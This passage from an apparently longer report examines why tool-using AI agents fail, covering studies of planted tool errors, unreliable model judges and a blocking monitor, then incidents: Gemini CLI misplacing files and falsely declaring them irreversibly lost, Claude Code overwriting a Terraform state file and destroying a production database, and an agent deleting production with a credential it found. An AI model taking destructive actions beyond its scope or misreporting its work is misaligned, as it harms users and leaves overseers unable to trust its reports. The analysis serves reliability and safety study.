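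Error messages help if the model knows the right answer. GPT-4o with access to documentation failed validation on 27 tasks, but on only 8 after up to three retries with Terraform's error messages. The small model benefited less from retries, and 27 of its 69 remaining failures were invented properties. Jouini points out that the error shows which name is wrong but not what the right one is, so a model that has never learned the right name can only guess again. Documentation supplies the right name, and letting the small model search it cut validation failures from 144 to 66.

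### What a valid file can still get wrong

These rejected files are more a nuisance than a danger, because Terraform stops before it changes anything. A file that passes may be worse, because a schema check confirms only that the names exist, that the required ones are present and that the values have the right type. It doesn't check whether the file describes what the user asked for, and a file can pass even if the model left out an optional encryption setting.

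Vargas and colleagues tested whether valid Terraform files were also secure. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks, with six versions of the prompt for each task, and ran each version five times. This produced 510 files per model. The share that passed `terraform validate` was 85.3% for GPT-5.4, 80.4% for a Claude Opus model and 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then ran the security scanners Checkov and Trivy on the files that passed. When the prompt did not mention security, none of the valid files compared for these three models passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy.

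Telling the models exactly which checks to satisfy had a large but uneven effect. With those instructions, 92.5% of the Claude files passed Trivy, against 79.2% for Gemini and 16.4% for GPT-5.4. The Checkov rates were 23.1%, 1.9% and 1.4%, respectively. A file can fail Checkov even if its data is encrypted, because Vargas and colleagues count a file as passing only if it has no failures at all. The two most common failures were missing event notifications and missing copies in a second region, and many companies would not want those features for every store. The Trivy results are better evidence that valid files can have serious faults, because the researchers counted only Trivy findings of medium severity or above.

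### Experiments with planted errors

Files that fail a check provide little evidence about what happens when a wrong call succeeds. Researchers have studied this by planting an error in an agent's run and seeing whether the agent recovers.

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) took runs in which an agent had used tools successfully, cut each one off partway, and added one false step and its result. Nine models then continued the runs, with 200 runs for each type of error. The false step was a call to an irrelevant tool, or a call to the right tool with empty parameters, a misspelt parameter name or a wrong value. GPT-4o judged whether the agent completed the task.

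The study's best-known finding is that parameter errors cut task success by more than 12% in most cases, while wrong tools cut it by less than 8%. The claim that parameter errors do more harm is better supported than the figures themselves. Only eight of the 27 combinations of a model and a parameter error show a fall of more than 12 percentage points, and wrong tools cut success by more than 8 points for two of the nine models.

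| Planted error | Average fall, three OpenAI models | Average fall, six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant tool | 2 points | 7 points |
| Empty parameters | 3 points | 8 points |
| Wrong parameter name | 5 points | 10 points |
| Wrong parameter value | 4 points | 16 points |

A wrong value did the most harm to the open models, and larger versions of those models handled it little better than smaller ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to blind trust in the returned result. The wrong tool in their tests was easy to spot because they picked it at random from tools unrelated to the task. An agent that picks the wrong one of two similar tools might not notice the mistake as easily.

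In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) introduced the error earlier, in the request to the tool. The agent used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. After the model wrote its first tool call, a program changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The agent then received the true result of the altered call and continued.

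Earlier versions of this paper, which called the set of tasks AgentProp-Bench, reported that an injected bad argument led to a wrong final answer about 62% of the time. Gurram has withdrawn that figure. The old method mostly selected runs in which the agent's own malformed call had failed, so the injected argument never reached a tool. It also scored answers with a text comparison that could not distinguish right temperatures from wrong ones.

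The new version compares two runs of the same task by the same model, one with the planted error and one without. Over 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the error to 74.5% with it. Those figures include many runs in which the agent never made a working call, so there was nothing to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash used no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, and its failure rate hardly changed. In the 376 pairs in which the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents got 277 of those 376 tasks right without the planted error, and they got 186 of the 277 (67%) wrong with it. That share is close to the withdrawn figure, but it comes from a direct comparison.

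To recover, the agent had to notice that it had data for the wrong city or patient and repeat the call, which it rarely did. Schema validation could not catch these errors because every planted value was valid.

The same experiment produced false tool results without any planted error. Agents reported a result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was a flaw in the program that ran the agents. The models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response, and the program accepted the answer without carrying out the request. Stopping the model after each request would prevent many of these false results.

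### Unreliable judges and a monitor that did not help

Many studies of agents use another language model to grade the answers. Gurram had a panel of three such models judge the 1,085 pairs. Under the panel's grading, the planted errors raised the failure rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22.0 points when a program checked each run against the correct tool results. On a simple text comparison, the answers with planted errors even scored slightly better than those without.

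The judges could not check whether the values in an answer were correct, because they saw a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and not the correct temperature. An answer with the right city and the wrong weather could therefore look fine. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with human markers ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. But the human markers saw the same descriptions. They agreed closely with one another, but in the 18 cases where they disagreed with the program, the tool data supported the program 16 times and the humans never (two cases were unclear). The missing information was therefore as much of a problem as the models, and judges given the correct values might do much better.

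Gurram also tested a monitor that blocked an agent's answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of all answers, which cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have cut it to 37.1%. Those scores came from the crude text comparison. When the program that had the correct results marked the same runs, 100 of the 186 blocked answers were for tasks the agent got wrong without the monitor, fewer than the 130 that random blocking would have caught.

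The monitor did not detect planted arguments either. It reacted to tool errors in 3.2% of runs with a planted argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. A valid call with the wrong patient number causes no error, and every number in the resulting answer comes from a tool.

### Correct results that the model miscopies

*Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, which Hoang presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined the last of the four errors in a working AI travel agent. The experiment used saved copies of real flight data so that every trial could start from the same correct results. It tested 50 queries with each of four ways of presenting the flights, for a total of 200 trials. In three of them, the model retyped the data, either as a formatted table or in one of two structured formats. In the other, the program sent the data straight to the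 user's screen and the model wrote only the accompanying text.

The retyped versions had 11–13% corruption, with wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none of these errors produced a warning. Forcing the model to follow a schema did no better on average. The direct route necessarily preserved everything, because the data never passed through the model. The 11–13% figure can overstate the share of cells with wrong values, because Hoang's method gives a score of zero to any table with the wrong number of rows, so one missing flight counts as the loss of the whole table.

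A follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two designs over 24 longer conversations in which users narrow down a list of flights step by step. When the model retyped the flights at every turn, 45.7% of turns were fully correct. When the program stored the flights and the model only translated each request into filter settings, 92.3% were. The gap reflects filtering as well as copying, because the model had to do both in the first design. Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the second design.

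Table size affected accuracy far more than conversation length. Hoang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first 5 rows of flight data for six routes, then more rows, asking the same question each time. The share of fully correct answers fell from 83% at 5 rows to 6% at 100. GPT-4o-mini began to fail with fewer than 10 rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 198, so better models can handle larger tables but still eventually fail.

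An agent that lists a hundred storage volumes and then retypes their identifiers into a command runs a similar risk, although its error rate could be quite different. If it alters an identifier, the command will probably fail because the new string is unlikely to match a real volume. But the command will run without an error if the agent leaves an identifier off a list of volumes to keep. A script that passes the list directly from one command to the next avoids both mistakes.

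Even the better design got 7.7% of turns wrong, mostly because the model translated a request into the wrong filter setting. The user then saw a table of real flights that didn't match the request. The design had removed copying errors because the model no longer handled the flight data, but the model still put wrong values in real fields.

### Why agents often recover when they answer questions

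*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, another ICML 2026 study, reports a more reassuring result. It used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took successful runs, replaced one important search result with a false, missing or irrelevant one, and let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. Across 3,175 runs with three models, 87.5% of judged runs still ended with the correct answer. In 54.8%, the agent reached the correct answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

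One altered result caused about one in eight HotpotQA runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, while in Gurram's experiment one altered argument that ran without an error caused two in three to fail. The rates most likely differ because the HotpotQA agents had other ways to reach the answer. They could search again, and a model may remember a fact from Wikipedia without searching. Gurram's simulated temperatures and patient records existed nowhere else, so an agent could find the right value only by repeating the call correctly.

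Other research supports the idea that the effect of a tool result depends on what the model already knows. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the same tool evidence can help a model with a weak belief and mislead one that was already right. *ToolGate* (2026) tested agents that interpret images and found that a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That is close to the loss in the HotpotQA study, and in both settings the agent had information besides the tool's output.

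The planted errors also differed in how noticeable they were. The HotpotQA agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results but usually overlooked fluent false ones. Gurram's agents received an accurate weather report for the wrong place, so they could find the mistake only by comparing the report with the request.

The choice of model accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of the HotpotQA runs, compared with 71–78% for Llama 3.3 70B. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4o lost only 2 to 3 points. But in Gurram's experiment, the failure rate of o3-mini rose by 34 points, even though it was the most accurate model when no errors were planted. That result is based on only 35 pairs.

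Scoring can explain only a little of the difference. Gurram's program required both the right tool call and the right answer, so an agent that reached the answer without correcting the call would still fail. But 135 of the 157 runs that failed for an uncorrected argument also gave values that the correct data did not support. Scoring can be decisive in other tests. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that by the sixth call, small models had lost about 70% of their ability because of their own earlier mistakes. It also warns that some tests compare each call with a fixed list of correct ones. After one mistake, the agent may never see the value it needs for the next call on that list, so the scoring rule makes recovery look impossible. The study recommends giving credit for a call that follows correctly from the value the agent has.

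### When a correction comes too late

The agents in the HotpotQA study could only look things up, and the study scored only their final answers. A false search result therefore didn't lower their score if they still reached the right answer. An agent that manages servers can act on a false result before it finds a better one. Suppose a stale report shows that a storage volume is unused. The agent deletes the volume at its fourth step, and at the sixth it reads that a database had been using it. Its final report may be accurate even though the data has been lost.

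For actions like this, the useful measure is how often an agent catches an error before the first irreversible step that depends on it. The 87.5% recovery rate does not measure this, because it includes agents that corrected themselves several steps later. It also includes the silent recoveries, which make up about five in eight of the successful recoveries. Silence does little harm in a quiz, but if the agent has already changed a system, nobody learns that something needs repair.

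Many faults also give the agent no reason to check a result before using it. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents with 12 kinds of tool fault and found that the agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong result, not by crashing. A timeout is a clear sign that a call should be retried, and automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only about 3 or 4 cases out of 10 whatever the researchers tried, because an old value looks just like a current one.

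Gurram's scoring comes closer to measuring what matters for irreversible actions. In tasks that change something, such as booking an appointment, a run counts as correct only if the successful changes are exactly the ones the user asked for. An agent that books the wrong patient and then the right one therefore fails. The tasks are still simulated, so a mistaken booking has no real consequences.

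Comparing a call's arguments with the user's request before the call runs might prevent the wrong booking, for example by checking that the patient number is the same in both. Gurram tried such a check on recorded runs and found that it could separate altered calls from normal ones, but cautions that this was partly built into the test, since the planted value always differed from the request. The check would also be harder to apply to a request such as "delete the old test database", where the agent has to work out which database the user means.

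## Gemini CLI, July 2025: moving files into a folder that did not exist

After a real failure, unlike in an experiment with planted errors, somebody has to work out which step was wrong, and the first explanation may also be false. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had destroyed his files. News sites and incident databases repeated the claim. Gupta later found the files at the top level of his C: drive. The site frontpage has a copy of the Hacker News discussion of his post, and its last comment quotes his retraction: "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search."

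The agent was still wrong to act as if it had put the files in a new folder on the desktop, because they were not there. But the folder probably existed somewhere else, which affects what kind of check would have caught the mistake.

### The session

Gupta works for the security company Cyware. In Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, a summary of a Mashable report, he describes himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer. He was comparing Gemini CLI with Anthropic's Claude Code and using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Creative Collaboration's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025), a repost of the Mashable article. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and his record of the session.

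He had started the agent in a test folder on his Windows desktop. He asked it to rename that folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was running in. As WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) recounts, it proposed to create a new folder and move the files there instead. It ran two commands:

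```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The first command is meant to create a folder. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, here the desktop, and the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The agent treated both commands as successful. When it next listed the test folder, the loose files were gone but the subfolders remained, because `move *` only moves files. The agent then moved the subfolders separately.

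Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the change. The agent searched, found nothing and apologised. It wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that its move commands had sent the files "to an unknown location", and that the loss was irreversible. It added that security limits prevented it from searching outside the test folder. If so, its shell commands could move files beyond the reach of its search tools.

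### How three files could become one

In his post, Gupta instead attributed the supposed loss to a failed `mkdir`, after which each file overwrote the one before it. He disclosed that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows commands and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

Suppose the test folder contains `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and there is no folder called `project` on the desktop. The Windows `move` command can also rename a file, so if the destination doesn't exist, the command takes the last part of the path as the file's new name. Three separate commands, with no request for confirmation, would do the following:

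| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `move a.txt ..\project` | The desktop has a file called `project` with the contents of `a.txt` |
| `move b.txt ..\project` | The contents of `b.txt` replace those of `a.txt` |
| `move c.txt ..\project` | Only the contents of `c.txt` survive |

Several readers on frontpage confirmed the renaming in the first row. The second command normally asks for confirmation before it overwrites anything, but a reader, layer8, pointed out that `move` doesn't ask when it runs from a batch file (a script of Windows commands). An agent that moved files one at a time from such a script could therefore lose all but one of them.

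Gupta's agent, however, used a single command with an asterisk to move the loose files. According to layer8 and another reader, Ukv, Windows does not run that command if the destination doesn't exist. It reports "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" and leaves the files where they are. A third reader, llm_nerd, said Windows creates the missing folder instead, but that would not destroy anything either. Gupta's post cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming behaviour, but readers who looked up the page could not find that behaviour described there.

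If the files had overwritten one another, one file with the missing folder's name should have been left on the desktop. A reader called clippyplz checked the output Gupta had published and found no such file.

### Where the files went

Part of the agent's explanation fits the session better than Gupta's does. The files had gone to a place the agent didn't know about, but they were not lost, and `mkdir` had probably not failed. If layer8 and Ukv are right about the asterisk, the destination must have existed for the loose files to leave the test folder. Ukv concluded from this that `mkdir` had created the folder in an unexpected place. Another reader, daxfohl, argued that the files had to be somewhere and suggested the root folder, where Gupta found them.

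The agent's account was mostly a guess, like many explanations agents give of their own mistakes. In a discussion on another forum, *Another AI fail*, a reader called immutable objected that an agent with a record of its commands should know where it had moved the files. But that record contained the path the agent had requested, which may not be the path Windows used.

A likely cause of the difference is the quotation marks around the folder's name, which Windows needs because the name contains a space. According to Gemini CLI's documentation from before October 2025, the program passed each command on Windows to `cmd.exe`, the traditional Windows command interpreter. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. In an unrelated project, Copilot (2026), in *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"*, traced a garbled path to a mismatch between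 Node.js and `cmd.exe`. Node.js puts a backslash before each inner quotation mark to show that the mark is part of the command, but `cmd.exe` treats the backslash as an ordinary character.

In Gupta's case, `cmd.exe` would have received the quoted path `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` as `\"..\anuraag_xyz project\"`. Without the quotation marks, that is `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. A Windows path that begins with a backslash starts at the top of the drive, and going up a level from there has no effect, so the path leads to `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. One command would then have created a folder at the top of the C: drive and the other would have moved the files into it, both without an error.

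This would explain why the files left the test folder, why nothing appeared on the desktop and why the files turned up where they did. However, it is an inference, and Gupta doesn't say in the quoted comment whether the files were inside a folder.

A misdirected deletion can destroy files that a misdirected move would only misplace. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an agent tried to delete one empty folder on the desktop. The user blames nested quotation marks for making the command target the whole C: drive. It deleted everything it had permission to delete, and the user had to reinstall Windows. *Agent wiped D* describes a similar loss on another drive, after the delete command ran without asking for confirmation. The reply to that report acknowledged a bug that was not specific to the user's computer.

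### A check after the first command

WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, in which a program reads back the result of a change it has just made. The agent should have made this check between `mkdir` and `move`, when all the files were still in place.

Checking whether `mkdir` returned an error would probably not have been enough. Gemini CLI's documentation recommends looking at the error output and the exit code, a number that is normally 0 if a command succeeds. But if `mkdir` created a folder in the wrong place, the exit code would still have been 0. A Cursor user reports in *Agent Shell tool silently no-ops* that every command returned 0 even though it did nothing, whenever the path of the project folder contained a `#`.

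The most obvious way to check the result is to list the new folder with `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. If the quotation marks were the problem, this command would have gone wrong in the same way and listed the folder on the C: drive. That folder was new and empty, as the agent expected. The first lines of the listing would have shown the true location, but the agent would have had to notice it.

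The command `dir ..` avoids the problem because it needs no quotation marks. It lists everything on the desktop, and the new folder would have been absent whether `mkdir` had failed or had created it elsewhere. The command changes nothing, so it is safe to run even when the agent is wrong about which directory it is in. The agent could then have stopped while every file was still in the test folder and told Gupta that the new folder was not on the desktop.

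Even if the agent had skipped the first check, a second one after `move *` would have limited the damage. The agent saw that the loose files had disappeared from the test folder, but it did not confirm that they had arrived anywhere before moving the subfolders to the same destination. Comparing the files at the destination with a list made beforehand would have stopped it before it moved the subfolders.

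Another Cursor bug shows why a check should not depend on the same information as the command. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, the user reiz_fizz reported that commands ran in one project's folder when the agent had specified another. The tool's output still listed the folder the agent had asked for. Cursor confirmed the bug and said the agent "has no way to detect the mis-routing". That is true if the agent relies on the tool's own output, but a separate command to print the current folder showed where commands were actually running. Cursor recommended full paths as a workaround, which also make it clearer where a file should go.

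### How the false report spread

The agent's apology did more lasting harm than its move commands, because the agent told Gupta that his data was gone for good, which gave him little reason to keep looking. Gemini and Claude later based their explanations of the loss on this false report. Gupta wrote in his retraction that the agent's responses and the two models' "analysis" had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole".

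WinBuzzer then presented the overwriting as fact, and the AI Incident Database based its entry on that article. The entry attributes the claim to Gupta but describes the files as permanently deleted, even though it links to the bug report where he withdrew that claim. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), whose summary is itself AI-generated, refers to "irreversible data loss". Anyone who uses these collections to count data losses will therefore include one that did not happen.

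The OECD entry also credits Google with "urgent patches", but it merges Gupta's case with a separate security flaw, in which text hidden in a file could make Gemini CLI run commands that sent private settings to an outsider. SC Media reports that the security company Tracebit told Google about this flaw on 27 June 2025 and that Google fixed it on 25 July. Tracebit's report came more than three weeks before Gupta's session, so the fix is not evidence that Google responded to him. Google does not appear to have made a public statement about his case.

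### Later versions and other agents

On 16 October 2025, Google replaced `cmd.exe` with PowerShell, a newer command interpreter, for running Gemini CLI's commands on Windows (kaluchi, 2026, *fix(core): prefer pwsh.exe over Windows PowerShell 5.1*). That source does not link the change to Gupta. The switch should prevent the misreading by `cmd.exe` described above, but it introduced another problem with quotation marks. The version of PowerShell that comes with Windows drops some of them when it passes a command to another program. In kaluchi's example, a command to print the word "test" fails because the word arrives without its quotation marks.

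That failure at least produces an error the agent can respond to. In April 2026 kaluchi proposed using the newer PowerShell 7 when it is installed. An automated rule closed the proposal twice in May because it lacked a required label, although a project maintainer had reopened it in between.

The tool has gone through many versions since. Gemini CLI (2026) announced version 0.54.0 on 6 August, and Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.64.0 on 14 October, with fixes for file operations and Windows terminal behaviour. Such fixes can make a command less likely to go to the wrong place, but whether an agent checks the result before its next step also depends on the model and its instructions.

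Like the incident collections, Gupta's single report can't show how often agents made this mistake in 2025 or make it now. Gemini 2.5 Pro is several generations old, and newer models may be more likely to list a folder before moving files into it. The session is also poor evidence for Gupta's conclusion that he should pay for Claude instead. In the frontpage discussion, a user called gpm described Claude Sonnet 4 deleting a whole file when asked to remove one function.

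If the quotation marks did cause the failure, though, a better model alone would not have prevented it. Any model could reasonably have written the same two commands, but the program that passed them to Windows changed their meaning. To catch the problem, a more careful model would have had to suspect a command that reported no error, and then check it in a way that did not repeat the fault.

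## DataTalks.Club, 2026: an agent ran Terraform with the wrong record of what existed

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live system behind DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Windows probably misread a reasonable command in Gupta's case, but here the Terraform command worked as documented. It deletes whatever is listed in a particular file, and the agent had replaced that file shortly before.

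The main source is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post-mortem by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He added details in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which differs from the post-mortem in places.

### What Terraform records

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes three representations of a system managed with Terraform. The configuration files describe the intended system. The state file lists the resources Terraform manages, such as servers and databases, and their identifiers in the cloud. The third representation is the cloud, which holds the real resources but has no central view of them, only a separate interface for each kind.

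Terraform needs the state file because a name in the configuration doesn't identify a real machine. In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the state file links a server called `foo` in the configuration to the real server `i-abcd1234`. By default, Terraform keeps this file in the folder where it runs, but HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage for teams.

HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* describes three main commands:

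- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real resources that the state file lists, and previews the changes needed to make them match.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes. It asks for confirmation first unless the user has told it not to.
- `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that the state file lists, also after asking. In one of HashiCorp's examples, the prompt warns, "There is no undo."

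The record often differs from the real system. *RIVA* (2026), a study of this "configuration drift", lists emergency fixes, automatic scaling and bugs in cloud interfaces among the causes. Drift usually means that a resource's recorded settings differ from its real ones. Grigorev's gap was bigger because his new computer had no record at all. Terraform doesn't search a cloud account for resources missing from its state file, so it plans to create them again.

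### How the agent came to delete production

Grigorev wanted to move a new website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud, AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he added the new site to the same setup so that the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it.

At about 10 p.m. on Thursday 26 February, he let the agent run `plan` and then `apply` while the state file was still on his old computer. In the Rootly interview, he recalls that the plan contained about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so `apply` started before he could react. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of the existing system, but Terraform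 had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to use Amazon's command-line program to find the new resources and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. The old state file, which listed production, replaced the one that listed the duplicates, and Grigorev didn't notice.

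The agent then had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. It said it would run `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. That was a sound reason to use Terraform on the duplicates, but the state file no longer listed them. Grigorev saw the command and let it run. At about 11 p.m. it deleted the course platform's database, private network, application servers, load balancers and the machine administrators connected through.

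The restored state file was older than the one it replaced, but it described production accurately enough for Terraform to find and delete the whole platform. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls the file "outdated", and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) calls it "stale", but if its identifiers had been out of date, the command would have deleted less.

### The same command with four state files

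Suppose one Terraform folder describes two websites. The course site has a database and a server, `db-1` and `server-1`, and is already live. The new site needs one server, which doesn't exist yet. The effect of each command depends on what the state file lists:

| Resources in the state file | Effect of `apply` | Effect of `destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| `db-1`, `server-1` (the live course site) | Creates the new site's server | Deletes the live course site |
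| None (a new laptop) | Creates a second database and two servers | Deletes nothing |
| `db-2`, `server-2`, `server-3` (the unwanted resources) | Changes nothing | Deletes the unwanted resources |
| `db-1`, `server-1` (the old file, put back) | Creates another server for the new site | Deletes the live course site and leaves the unwanted resources |

Grigorev thought he was in the third row's situation, where `destroy` would have been the right command, but replacing the file had put him in the fourth. He wrote in his post-mortem that the command deleted "more than just the temporary duplicates", but it should have left any duplicates that were missing from the old file.

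A preview could have revealed the mistake. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what the command would delete without deleting it. But the list is easy to misread here, because `db-1` and `db-2` come from the same description and have the same name in the configuration. Either preview would list the course database for deletion, and only details such as the identifiers would differ. The length of the list was another clue. Because Grigorev had stopped `apply` partway, a complete list of the platform's resources would have been longer than the list of duplicates.

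Running `destroy` is risky when two sites share a state file, even if the file is accurate. If both sites are live and the user asks an agent to remove the new one, a plain `destroy` removes both. The `-target` option can limit the command to particular resources. If each site had its own folder and state file, running `destroy` in the new site's folder could not delete the course database.

Terraform has a safeguard against mixing up state files, but it applies only when a user uploads a file with Terraform's own `state push` command. According to HashiCorp's *Command* page on `state push`, Terraform refuses a file if its "lineage", a value that identifies a series of state files, differs from the current file's. The agent unpacked an archive over the existing file, so this check never ran.

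An agent can also delete data without using `destroy`, because Terraform makes some changes by deleting a resource and creating a new one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes an agent that was adding passwordless login to a service. It repeatedly made edits to the Terraform files that replaced, or would have replaced, the store of user accounts. The developer said the changes had destroyed existing users' data, and a later plan would have deleted the store again.

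### What happened to the backups

Grigorev wasn't worried at first because AWS backed up the database every night. But the console listed no snapshots (saved copies of the database). The event log recorded a backup at 00:24 on Thursday, according to a caption preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), but that backup was gone.

A commenter in a discussion copied by frontpage quotes the agent's message as "No snapshots found. The database is completely lost." The first sentence matched what the AWS account showed, but the second was false. Gemini CLI had made a similar claim about Gupta's files. Grigorev, however, contacted AWS.

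The agent did not need a separate command to delete the backups. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups in the same region unless the user chooses to keep them. Manual snapshots survive, as do automated backups copied to another region. Terraform also deletes the automated backups by default, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation for Terraform's Amazon plug-in. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, engineers at the software company GitLab had proposed changing this default in their own setup in case Terraform ever deleted a database by mistake.

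At around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that promised an answer within an hour and added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes. It confirmed that the database and all its visible snapshots were gone, but found one snapshot that his console didn't show. AWS made this snapshot available about 24 hours after the deletion, and Grigorev rebuilt the database from it.

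The `courses_answer` table contained 1,943,200 rows after the recovery. Grigorev reports that everything was restored, but he doesn't give a row count from before the deletion. If the snapshot was the nightly one, it was almost a day old when the agent deleted the database, and answers students submitted on Thursday could be missing.

Grigorev could not have counted on this outcome. According to AWS's documentation, support might be able to recover a deleted database for up to six days, but deleted automated backups are unrecoverable. In the Hacker News discussion dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, a commenter called otterley, who claims to have worked at AWS for many years, was surprised that support could help at all. Otterley suggests that support merely located a final snapshot, which AWS takes by default when it deletes a database. This doesn't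 fit Grigorev's account well, because AWS told him the request had specified deleting everything, and a final snapshot should have been visible in his console.

### The agent's mistake and the owner's decisions

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup* also blames poor supervision and broad permissions. The facts support this, since Grigorev rejected the agent's advice to separate the projects, kept the only state file on one computer, turned off permission requests and allowed `destroy` without reading a preview.

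But accepting responsibility doesn't settle what caused the deletion. Grigorev had supplied the archive for comparison, and the agent used it to overwrite the file that a safe cleanup depended on. It then ran `destroy` without checking what the new file listed. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had evidence of the change that Grigorev lacked. He says in the interview that, working by hand, he would not have put the production state file in that folder and then run `destroy`.

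Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, notes that Claude Code can ask for permission before it takes certain actions. But Grigorev saw the `destroy` command and thought it made sense, so he would probably have approved it. He would have had a better chance of noticing the problem if the request had listed the resources and their identifiers.

The most convincing reading is that the agent's mistake caused the deletion and Grigorev's setup determined how much it could delete. If he had followed the agent's first advice, the missing state file would not have mattered that night, because the new site would have started with an empty record anyway. A later `destroy` in its folder would have removed only the new site.

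*TAP* (2026) tests agents with a similar trap. In one task, a user asks an agent to remove four services from a test cluster called `qa`. In 10% of runs, that name secretly points to the production cluster, which has no backups of those services. An agent that never checks where the name points would still succeed in the other 90%, so a high success rate on such tasks is weak evidence that the agent checks.

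### What Grigorev changed

Most of Grigorev's changes correspond to a particular step in the chain:

| What went wrong | What he changed |
|---|---|
| Both sites shared one Terraform project | He gave the new site its own project |
| The state file was on his old computer | He moved it to S3, Amazon's file storage |
| The agent replaced the state file | He stopped the agent from writing files in Terraform work |
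| The agent ran `destroy` without a preview | He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself |
| One command could delete the database | He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS |
| The backups disappeared with the database | He stores separate backups in S3, outside Terraform's control |

In his post-mortem, Grigorev calls moving the state file the most important change. It would have prevented the duplicates, because Terraform on the new computer would have had a record of the existing platform. But it doesn't make `destroy` safer, because a correct state file for the course platform lists the live database, so a mistaken `destroy` would still target it. Separate projects and deletion protection address that risk more directly, although someone with enough access can turn the protection off.

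He also began testing the backups. Every night, an automated process creates a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query on it and then stops the database to save money. It keeps that copy until the next one passes the same test. This would reveal a broken backup within about a day, and it leaves a recent copy ready to start if production fails.

Grigorev kept both projects in the same AWS account. He told Rootly that blocking individual commands is not enough, because a capable agent can find another way to do the same thing. Ideally, he said, an agent should have no access to production. For a project he runs alone, he decided separate accounts weren't worth the extra work.

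## PocketOS, April 2026: a guess about scope deleted a production database

Grigorev concluded that an agent should ideally have no access to production. Two months after his outage, an agent working on another company's staging system deleted that company's production database with a credential it found in a file.

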